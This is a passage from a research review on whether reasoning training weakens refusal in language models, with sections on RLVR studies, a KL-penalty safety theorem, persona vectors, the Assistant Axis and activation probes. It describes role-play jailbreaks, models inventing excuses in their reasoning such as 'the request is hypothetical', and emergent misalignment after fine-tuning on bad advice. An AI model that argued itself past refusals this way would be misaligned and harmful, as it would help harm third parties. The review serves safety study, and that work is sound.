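| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

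The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model that already complied with most harmful requests. The larger improvement may not be a gain in safety. After training with REINFORCE++, the share of BeaverTails answers that the HarmBench judge classified as harmful fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the other judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench judge doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have given less useful answers to harmful requests without refusing more often.

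All three chat models gave harmful answers slightly more often after RLVR, with rates rising by between about half a point and 4 points. The rise for the model trained on code is well within the noise. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is nearly four standard errors if one treats the two samples as independent, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. There was no similar rise on the four smaller benchmarks. These results suggest that RLVR weakens refusal somewhat in chat models, though far less than supervised training did from the same starting point.

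But the chat models didn't learn much from RLVR either. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME, which is about one more problem solved out of 30. The supervised models that started from the same checkpoint scored above 50% on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths lost a point on MATH500 and solved about two more problems on AIME. By contrast, UniReason's AIME score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%.

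In this study, the models with trained refusals had very little effective RL. The two GRPO runs with substantial gains in maths both started from pretrained models. It is still unknown whether a chat model keeps refusing through enough RL to turn it into a strong reasoning model, and this case matters most for the context-shift hypothesis.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both found that s1.1-32B gave harmful answers far more often than the chat model it came from. Its rate was 60% or more in Yong and Bach's study and 44% in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, as scored by the HarmBench judge. This gap is unsurprising because the studies used different requests and Yong and Bach counted vaguer answers as harmful. The studies disagree about RL, but they tested very different RL models. UniReason started without chat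 training, Nemotron started from a distilled model, and the chat models in the Duke and Amazon study had only a little RL.

The prompt may matter as well. Yong and Bach used the system prompt that each model's developers recommend, so they tested each model roughly as people would use it. The Duke and Amazon researchers used the same bare prompt for every model before, during and after RL, with plain labels for the user and the assistant and then an instruction to think step by step. They chose it to avoid extra safety cues, and it keeps their comparison fair, but it means they tested the pre-RL chat models in an unfamiliar format.

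Under the context-shift hypothesis, this choice could hide most of the effect. Suppose a chat model refuses 95% of requests in its own template and 85% in the bare template. If RL moves the model into the bare template without weakening its refusals, the refusal rate in that template will be 85% both before and after training. The researchers would correctly report no change, but a user who switched from the old chat model to the new reasoning model would see the refusal rate fall by 10 percentage points.

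There is a hint of this in the numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests in the bare format, as scored by the HarmBench judge, which is fairly strict about what counts as harmful. Yong and Bach found a rate under 5% for the same model, the parent of s1.1-7B, even though they used a looser definition of harm. The studies used different requests, which might explain the gap. Settling the matter would require testing the chat models from before and after RLVR in both formats. The Duke and Amazon researchers tested their RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model without the step-by-step instruction, and its harmfulness scores changed, but they don't report the same comparison for the model from before RL.

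Differences in judging can also change measured refusal rates as much as RLVR does in the chat models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call evaluations by language-model judges brittle and point out that small changes in set-up can shift results by as much as the gains papers report. A rise of 2 or 4 points might disappear under a different judge, though a fall of 60 points would remain under almost any.

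### What the safety theorem covers

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also gives a mathematical argument that RLVR should not affect safety. The argument is valid under its assumptions, but it doesn't apply to the harmful requests that matter here.

The researchers treat a model's answer as the result of two steps. First the model picks a general course for the answer, such as refusing or complying, and then it writes the words. They assume that each course has a fixed chance of earning the reward and a fixed chance of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each course a probability proportional to

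old probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

RL therefore tilts the old model towards whatever earns reward, and a small β allows a steeper tilt.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time, and that complying gets a reward of 1 and refusing gets 0. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of complying by e², or about 7.39, and the probability of refusing by 1. The relative weights are then 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for refusing and 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37 for complying, so compliance rises from 5% to 0.37/1.32 = 28%. If both responses get the same reward, the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same number and compliance stays at 5%.

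The general result is that

change in the safety rate = covariance of safety and weight ÷ average weight,

where the weight is exp(reward ÷ β) and the old model supplies the probabilities. In the example, the covariance is about −0.30 and the average weight is 1.32, which gives the same fall of 23 percentage points. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and the model remains exactly as safe as before. The researchers argue that a well-designed verifiable reward meets this condition because it pays nothing outside its task.

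They also give an upper limit on how much the rate can change when safety and reward do go together, based on how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. This limit offers little protection, because in the example above it allows a change of about 106 percentage points, which is more than any rate can change. The penalty in real training is also far weaker than the β of 0.5 in the example. Their own runs used 0.001 or less, and at that strength the optimal policy in the example would comply almost every time.

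The more basic problem is that the theorem covers only the training prompts, because the reward and the KL penalty apply only to them. The proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately, as though the model could change its answer to one without affecting any other. For a prompt outside training, such as a request for help with fraud, the objective therefore neither pushes the model to start complying nor keeps it refusing.

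A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answer to another. The context-shift hypothesis depends on this spillover. The proof's setup excludes spillover, so it isn't evidence against the hypothesis. If a developer included harmful requests in the training set and gave every answer to them zero reward, the KL penalty would hold the model to its old behaviour on those requests, and the theorem would apply.

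Reasoning training does discourage a model from saying it can't solve a maths problem, because saying so earns no reward, while a guess is sometimes right. One might expect the habit of answering to spread to other prompts where declining would be better.

The factual questions in Tu and colleagues give a rough test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version distilled from R1 left 76 and an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. At 14 billion parameters, the counts were 1,136, 102 and 103. Supervised training on reasoning is therefore enough to make a model attempt nearly every question, and the RL-trained models leave about as few unanswered. These counts don't show what RL would do if applied directly to a chat model. They also cover factual questions rather than harmful requests, and a model could stop admitting that it doesn't know an answer while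 still refusing to help with a crime.

### Refusals in the wrong places

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, made the broadest comparison of the three training methods. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, grouped as chat models, models trained by RL, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1 models. The last two groups both learned by supervised training on written reasoning. In their one test of harmful requests, they compared only chat models with distilled ones and found that safe responses fell from 80% to 20%. For RL, they report related behaviour such as offensive language and refusals of harmless questions.

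| Measure | Chat models | RL | Distilled from R1 | s1.1 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral system prompt | 17.7% | 31.4% | 20.3% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity score, system prompt forbids it | 13.5% | 20.9% | 13.8% | 40.9% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral system prompt | 4.9% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Refusals of simple moral questions | 0.5% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 82.7% |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 77.4% |

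In the toxicity test, the model receives the start of an offensive passage and a request to continue it. The RL models wrote more offensive continuations than the chat models, even when the system prompt prohibited them. They also agreed with stereotypes about three times as often. If these differences come from RL, rewarding correct answers can change a model's behaviour on tasks far from maths.

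The moral questions asked whether some everyday act was wrong, such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist would hurt. The RL models refused far more of these harmless questions than the chat models did, but they refused fewer questions about events they couldn't have known about. This looks more like a loss of judgement about when to refuse than a general loss of the ability to refuse. *Persistent Personas?* found something similar when it assigned personas to models.

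These differences are hard to attribute to RL itself, for much the same reason as with Nemotron. The RL group consisted of DeepScaleR-1.5B and two Qwen3-4B models, one of which was an ordinary Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on. For that model, researchers can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training. The groups also contain models of different sizes, so differences between their averages could reflect model size as well as training method.

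DeepScaleR may not be a clean case of RL on a chat model either. Kini and colleagues treat it as a Qwen2.5 chat model after RL, and they measured how far its answers had moved from that model's. On the toxicity prompts with a neutral system prompt, the KL divergence was 346 for DeepScaleR, 357 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and 474 for the s1.1 model of the same size. The similarity of the first two figures suggests that DeepScaleR may have started from the distilled model, like Nemotron. On moral questions, the divergence was 19 for DeepScaleR and 27 for the distilled model.

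Kini and colleagues suggest that this kind of drift drives the loss of safety. The s1.1 series fits that explanation, with both the largest drift and the highest toxicity. The distilled group fits less well, because its 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted slightly further than DeepScaleR on toxicity prompts, yet the distilled models were less toxic on average than the RL models. The measure can't show whether a model's persona has changed. It also adds up differences over a whole response, so a model that writes long reasoning will score high even if each word is only slightly less likely than before. Kini and colleagues acknowledge this effect of length and present the measure as a diagnostic rather than a cause.

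### What developers' reports can show

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are one place to look for refusal rates in the strongest reasoning models. Kini and colleagues checked what eight such reports and their open-source equivalents cover. The reports on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 include safety evaluations, but those on Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 do not.

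As with the released DeepSeek-R1, however, a finished model's refusal rate doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning RL, because safety training during or after the RL may have changed it. Suppose two models both refuse 95% of harmful requests as chat assistants. Maths RL lowers one model's rate to 60% and leaves the other's unchanged, and then safety training brings both to 98%. Their system cards would report the same refusal rate. Restoring refusals might not take much effort, since Yong and Bach got a reasoning model to refuse again by adding only 50 safety examples to its training data.

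A high refusal rate in a system card is good for users, but it doesn't show how much RL damaged refusal along the way, if at all. To show that, a developer would need to publish the refusal rates from just before and just after the task-only stage of RL, measured on the same requests in the same chat template.

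## How persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are measured

Researchers have to measure a model's activations to tell whether reasoning RL changes its persona and not only its wording. A persona vector tracks a single trait, such as malice, while the Assistant Axis tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character. The main results on the axis fit poorly with the context-shift hypothesis, because coding and other bounded tasks keep models near the assistant end.

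### From a described trait to a direction

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the network passes to the next layer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced an automated five-step method for finding the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait.

1. The researcher describes the trait, and a language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions. For "impolite", one prompt might demand harsh replies and the other polite ones.
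2. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts.
3. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows this procedure with 20 questions, drops answers that score below 50 on either.
4. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each kind of prompt.
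5. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector:

persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

To read the trait in a new activation, the researcher projects it onto the vector:

projection = (activation · persona vector) ÷ length of the vector,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The effect of fine-tuning is then the difference between two projections on the same prompts:

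shift = projection of the mean activation after training − projection of the mean activation before.

The vector can also change behaviour. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + c × persona vector.

A positive c should strengthen the trait and a negative c should weaken it. When Chen and colleagues added their "evil" vector, the model began to describe unethical acts, and their "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user.

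As an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and a model's mean activation is (5, 4) when it is impolite and (2, 0) when it is polite. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. On everyday questions, the model's mean activation is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (4, 2) afterwards. Its projection onto the persona vector rises from (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2 to (4×3 + 2×4)/5 = 4. The shift is 2, or 40% of the distance between the polite and impolite means.

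If fine-tuning had instead moved the mean activation to (−2, 4), the projection would still be 2, even though the activation would have moved more than twice as far. Steering along the vector likewise corrects only the projection. Adding −0.4 times the vector to (4, 2) gives (2.8, 0.4), which returns the projection to 2 but doesn't return the activation to (2, 1).

### How well the shift predicts a change in behaviour

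Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on datasets designed to produce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and on others that merely contained mistakes. A dataset of wrong answers to school maths problems brought out all three traits. Across the fine-tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model later expressed that trait, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along the other traits' vectors also correlated with that trait's expression, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.86, so each vector partly measures a more general change.

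They could also estimate the change before training by projecting the training answers and the model's own answers onto the vector and comparing the two. Training answers further along a trait's vector tended to produce more of the trait.

These results show that training can shift a model's persona and that persona vectors can detect the shift. They don't show that reasoning RL causes such a shift, because the training was supervised and used wrong maths answers, whereas RL rewards correct ones. The traits measured are also not quite the ones relevant to refusal. A model that treats every request as an exercise might stop refusing without becoming more evil, and the evil vector could miss the change.

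The training method can reverse the direction of the shift. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, moved the activations towards a misaligned persona, and 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from that persona, and 0.3% of answers to those questions were misaligned. If two kinds of supervised training on identical data can move activations in opposite directions, results from supervised training are a poor basis for predicting what RL will do.

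### Building the Assistant Axis

To measure a persona vector, a researcher must first name a trait. Lu and colleagues wanted to know how personas differ in general and where the default assistant falls among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all chat models without reasoning training. They turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

*The Assistant Axis* uses a list of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers, and a judge model decided whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The paper then averaged the activations over the tokens of the full and partial answers separately, so a role could have two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

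The researchers then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was close to the extreme of the second group, though it fell well inside the range on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the axis directly as

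Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors.

At the middle layer, the similarity between the Assistant Axis and the leading direction was above 0.71 in every model, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

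Lu and colleagues tested steering towards the assistant end against jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a character. Steering reduced the jailbreaks' success rate significantly, but outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly, the models still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested a boycott instead of vandalism.

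The Assistant Axis is probably not the only way to measure the assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play activations and treats it as a measuring scale rather than the assistant's one true location.

### Which conversations cause drift

To see whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal assistant range in the coding and writing conversations, and moved well away from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations. This pattern held for all three tested models, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

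The model drifted most when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and how-to questions kept it near the assistant end of the axis.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the latest message. Any comparison of two checkpoints has to use the same prompts, or it may measure differences between the prompts instead of the checkpoints.

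Drift is also loosely associated with harmful behaviour. In a separate test on Qwen, the model answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the Assistant Axis during the first answer correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered the second request harmfully. Harmful answers were very rare when the model had started near the assistant end. Further away, their frequency depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon helped with harmful requests more often.

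### Problem-solving is close to the assistant

The assistant and problem-solver personas are close together on the Assistant Axis, although the context-shift hypothesis suggests that training on maths and code pulls a model away from the first and towards the second. Engineers, analysts and examiners are among the roles at the assistant end, and Lu and colleagues included "debugger" in a list of 50 assistant-like roles. "Methodical" and "conscientious" are among the traits most similar to Gemma's default assistant.

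Technical questions can even return a model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model returned to the assistant range. It had consistently helped with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, for a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

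If the model is near the assistant end whenever it works on code, reasoning RL may be changing the assistant's own habits rather than training a different character. Refusal could still fall, but it would probably fall in the old chat context too. Refusal would then be weakened, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it is displaced.

I would not treat the hypothesis as refuted, though. Lu and colleagues measured how fixed models shift during coding conversations, and thousands of training updates on coding problems could shift a model differently. Competition maths was not one of their four settings. The axis also mainly contrasts the assistant with theatrical characters, so a detached problem-solver that never considers refusing could sit at the same point as a careful assistant. In Llama, the third-largest direction of variation has mathematicians and robots at one end and idealists and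 altruists at the other. A move towards a detached problem-solver might show up there without changing the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

Very long coding sessions may also have a different effect from 15-turn conversations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a real session of 1,242 turns at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python after the coding session. A judge model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length. The drop often appeared early in the session and did not keep growing. However, the scores are based on the wording of the answers, not on activations, and a lower score does not necessarily mean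 that a model has become more willing to help with a crime.

### Where the measurements can mislead

#### The extraction prompts

A persona vector depends on the prompts used to extract it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted three "evil" vectors, one each from descriptions of a cruel character, dialogue and stories. All three made the model more evil, by an average of about 10 to 13 points out of 100, but they brought out different aspects of the trait. Smaller changes to the prompts may not matter much, since *PERSONA* (2026) reports only modest differences when different language models write the contrasting prompts.

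Two very different vectors can also have a similar effect. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares two sets of vectors for imitating an author's style. The two sets were nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors would be, but imitated the style about equally well. A model could therefore acquire a trait through one direction while a researcher measuring only the other saw no shift.

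Vectors may also work less well outside the setting they came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors and finds that their effect drops significantly when the task changes to summarising or writing emails. For reasoning models, it may matter whether the vector comes from the thinking or from the final answer. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) derives vectors for the same traits from both. In one example, someone presses the model to give up its rest day. The model gives in and admits it is caving to pressure when steered with the vector from thinking text, but declines when steered with the vector from answers.

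#### The checkpoint

These vectors seem to keep working as training continues. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest usable ones, from 0.22% of the way through, had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones but still steered the finished chat model. It is therefore reasonable to apply a vector from before RL to the model after it.

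However, steering by the same amount along the same vector may affect two checkpoints differently. Steering towards evil worked less well on the preference-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the supervised version before it. A projection of 4 might therefore accompany rude answers in one checkpoint and polite ones in the next. Researchers should check how steering with the vector affects each model before comparing projections.

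*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that if the model and the prompt change together, an audit may attribute an effect of the prompt to the model update. As with refusal rates, a fair comparison would test both checkpoints with both templates.

#### Length and format

Averaging over response tokens can make a change of format look like a change of persona. Suppose a chat model answers with a 100-token explanation whose average projection on an assistant direction is 5. After RL, it writes 900 tokens of equations, with an average projection of 1, before giving the same explanation. The overall mean falls from 5 to 1.4, although the explanation is as assistant-like as before. Lu and colleagues found that the main persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. They think the rest probably reflects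 content and syntax, both of which reasoning training changes.

One precaution is to measure at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Another is to control the text, as *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does by extracting personality vectors from pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. The words of the response were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker.

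Even then, persona and style were not fully separate. Nadaf compared the small set of directions for persona with a similar set for style and found an overlap of 0.18, where 1 is complete overlap and chance gives about 0.002. Most of the persona signal was not style, but the measurement might still show a small persona change in a model that had only become more formal.

#### Correlation and cause

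Training may produce both a persona shift and a fall in refusal without one causing the other. Nadaf's experiments show how to test for causation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training cut this to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence of causation in one model, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may explain some of the reduction in misalignment.

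Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result from a similar intervention. When they steered a model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise it. Chen and colleagues' method may suggest why. They prevented bad traits by steering towards them during training, so that the weights no longer had to shift towards the trait to fit the data. Steering away might make the weights shift further towards it. If so, steering away from a persona during training isn't enough to prevent it, even when the persona direction does control behaviour.

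## What activation measurements show in reasoning-trained models

Researchers have measured activations in several reasoning models and consistently found that, after supervised training on written reasoning, a model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model is more inclined to comply. None of the measurements shows that a model has left its assistant persona, mainly because almost all of them track compliance, refusal or single traits. There is much less evidence on reasoning RL. Two studies compare a model before and after RL, and both found small changes, but neither measured how close the model was to its assistant persona.

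### A shift towards compliance

Yong and Bach measured a "compliance" direction in s1.1-7B, a Qwen chat model trained to reason on about 1,000 worked examples. They extracted the direction from the parent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because it responds better to system prompts. One system prompt told the model to provide whatever users asked for without questioning their intentions, and the other told it to refuse everything. The questions came from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

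Yong and Bach then gave both models the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and projected the activation at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. They describe the parent's score as highly negative and s1.1's as strongly positive, with the gap opening in the later layers. However, their graph's scale appears to run only from −40 to 0, which would not include positive scores, so it is safer to conclude only that s1.1 scored much higher than its parent.

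The sign of a projection means little. In the invented example of polite and impolite answers, the polite answers had a mean activation of (2, 0). Its projection onto the impoliteness vector is (2×3 + 0×4)/5 = 1.2, which is positive even though the answers are polite. Yong and Bach had the same problem with a second direction, for perceived harmfulness. Harmful requests scored below zero when the direction came from response tokens and far above zero when it came from prompt tokens. A projection is informative when it differs between two models on the same prompts, as it did here for compliance.

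The difference appears before the chain of thought, so training had already changed how s1.1 processed the request, and the thinking block can't fully explain its behaviour. But a model about to write "Okay, so I need to figure out" probably has different activations from one about to apologise, so the score may partly reflect that s1.1 now opens with reasoning.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for a similar shift after fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model. The rate of harmful answers roughly doubled in both. They built a safety direction by pairing each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant reply, running both versions through the original model, and subtracting the mean activation for compliance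 from the mean for refusal. They then measured each layer's displacement, the shift along this direction from before training to after. A negative displacement means a move away from refusal.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, displacement was negative (away from refusal) in all five of the layers where training had the most effect specific to harmful requests, with a mean of −7.08. In the smaller model, the direction varied by layer, and the mean was −0.013. Yet the harmful-answer rate rose by almost as much in the smaller model (from 10.0% to 20.3%) as in the larger one (from 13.3% to 25.3%), so a net move away from refusal can't be the full explanation.

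Zhu and colleagues report that the models lost more safety on prompts with larger shifts away from refusal. The rank correlations were 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger one, so the size of the shift accounts for about 23% and 8% of the variation in ranks. Both correlations are positive, but Zhu and colleagues count a move away from refusal as negative, so their reading holds only if they also counted a rise in harm as negative.

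Zhu and colleagues did not find the effect, a fall in safety without a loss of reasoning ability, in every case. It was absent in two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in Gemma 3 4B, in Ministral 3 3B, and when they trained the smallest Qwen model on MetaMathQA, a set of step-by-step maths solutions without think tags. Reasoning got worse in the Gemma, Ministral and MetaMathQA runs, so those results are weak evidence that reasoning training can be safe.

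They also ran an intervention, which is better evidence than the correlations. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × mean squared displacement over the chosen layers.

With this penalty, the harmful-answer rate after training was 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one, about the same as before training. Scores on graduate-level science questions ended 2 to 4 points below the original models'. In the smaller model, the penalty had to cover 14 layers to work. When it covered only seven, it held those layers in place, but the shift persisted in later layers and safety did not recover.

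After ordinary fine-tuning, harmful answers occurred mostly in responses that used extended thinking. In the larger model, the penalty restored safety by making the model use extended thinking less often. This link between the new format and failed refusals is some of the best support for the context-shift hypothesis in the activation studies. However, it fits the thinking-block explanation equally well, and the training was supervised rather than RL.

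Zhu and colleagues favour a version of the overlapping-weights explanation. They extracted a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions and found that it pointed slightly away from the safety direction, with an average similarity of about −0.13 in the middle and later layers. They infer that better reasoning slightly reduces safety. But the correct solutions were reference answers from the benchmarks, while the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts. The direction may therefore partly reflect a difference in writing style, and training towards a textbook style could have the same effect as training towards correctness.

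### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply more often because it no longer detects harm, or because detecting harm no longer leads it to refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested these explanations with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. After reasoning training, a probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second probe, meant to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

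*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in Qwen3-4B by comparing the model with its thinking mode on and off, without changing any weights. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable in both modes. With thinking off, the signals for refusing and complying were also separable, especially inside the empty thinking block that the model receives in this mode. With thinking on, these two signals overlapped throughout the chain of thought, and the model gave harmful answers more often.

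They traced part of this to certain attention heads, components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. When the model refused with thinking off, these heads focused on the empty thinking block. Removing them weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. So the written thinking seems to interfere with refusal directly, which fits the thinking-block explanation.

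Yan and colleagues report that supervised training on maths problems also made the refusal signal less distinct, even with thinking off. This looks more like weakened refusal than displaced refusal, because refusal had worked well in that mode. Training on the same questions with a copying task barely changed the harmful-answer rate (−0.05 percentage points, compared with +5.27 for a reasoning task), so exposure to mathematical text alone is probably not the cause. The copying task doesn't rule out an effect of voice, since a model that copies text is not writing like a problem-solver.

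Yong and Bach tracked compliance and perceived harmfulness sentence by sentence through s1.1-7B's chain of thought. Across 102 examples, self-jailbreaking sentences, those containing an invented excuse for helping, raised compliance by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they regenerated each sentence until it contained no excuse, the changes were close to zero (−0.2 and 0.1). The preceding text was identical in both cases, so the excuse caused the difference.

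Among the excuses, treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most, by 4.4, and assuming a benign user lowered perceived harmfulness most, by 4.1. Speculating that the act might be legal somewhere had the smallest effect on both measures.

Steering could undo the effect of an excuse. Yong and Bach added the perceived-harmfulness direction to the activations just after the excuse, and refusals became more common as they increased the strength. In one case, s1.1 had been planning a website to promote white supremacy, with the excuse that it was an educational exercise. After steering, its reasoning raised the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and it refused. Steering away from compliance also restored refusals.

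s1.1 could therefore still refuse after reasoning training. This doesn't show that lower perceived harmfulness originally caused the drop in refusals, because strongly pushing almost any model towards seeing harm would probably make it refuse more, as would giving it a cautious persona.

Excuses may also matter mainly in models already inclined to comply. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 with a few safety examples, which lowered its compliance score. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

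### Compliance is not a persona

Yong and Bach interpret s1.1's higher score as "a more compliant persona", but their measurement doesn't support a conclusion that broad. They extracted the compliance direction by telling a model to comply or to refuse, so it should track something close to refusal itself. A higher score in a model that answers more harmful requests shows where in the network the change appears and how early, but not what sort of character the model is expressing. A very obliging assistant might score as high as a detached problem-solver.

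In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted their own compliance direction and measured its similarity to the Assistant Axis in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the parent of s1.1-7B. The similarity is negative if the two point in opposing directions.

| Pair of directions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and Assistant Axis | +0.127 | +0.100 |
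| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.060 | −0.118 |
| Compliance and refusal | −0.279 | −0.180 |

These relationships are weak but probably real, since comparisons with a random direction gave values within 0.045 of zero. If Qwen's activation moved 10 units along the compliance direction, it would move only about 1.3 units along the Assistant Axis, towards the assistant. Steering along the compliance direction still suppressed refusal in both models, so a model can evidently stop refusing without moving away from the default assistant on this axis.

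OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) comes closer to showing that training can suppress the assistant persona. It examines versions of GPT-4o that became malicious on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow topic. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature whose activation fell most in the misaligned models responds to explanatory, instructional text with a tone like ChatGPT's. Increasing that feature's activation cut misaligned answers to below 1% without making the models incoherent.

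This feature also links persona to the chat template in the model's activations. It is most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is stronger than any other feature. If models generally represent the assistant role at that marker, a template without it might establish the role less firmly. That is an inference from one feature in one model, and OpenAI did not test other templates.

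This evidence applies to reasoning RL only by analogy, because the training was supervised, the data contained bad advice, and the outcome was malice rather than a failure to refuse. Two details also weaken the analogy's support for the context-shift hypothesis. OpenAI found that lowering assistant-related features in the original model could make it misaligned only to a limited extent, so losing some of the assistant persona may not be enough to cause harm. The main assistant-related feature also responds to clear explanations, so training on maths might strengthen it.

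### Problem-solving roles in the text and the activations

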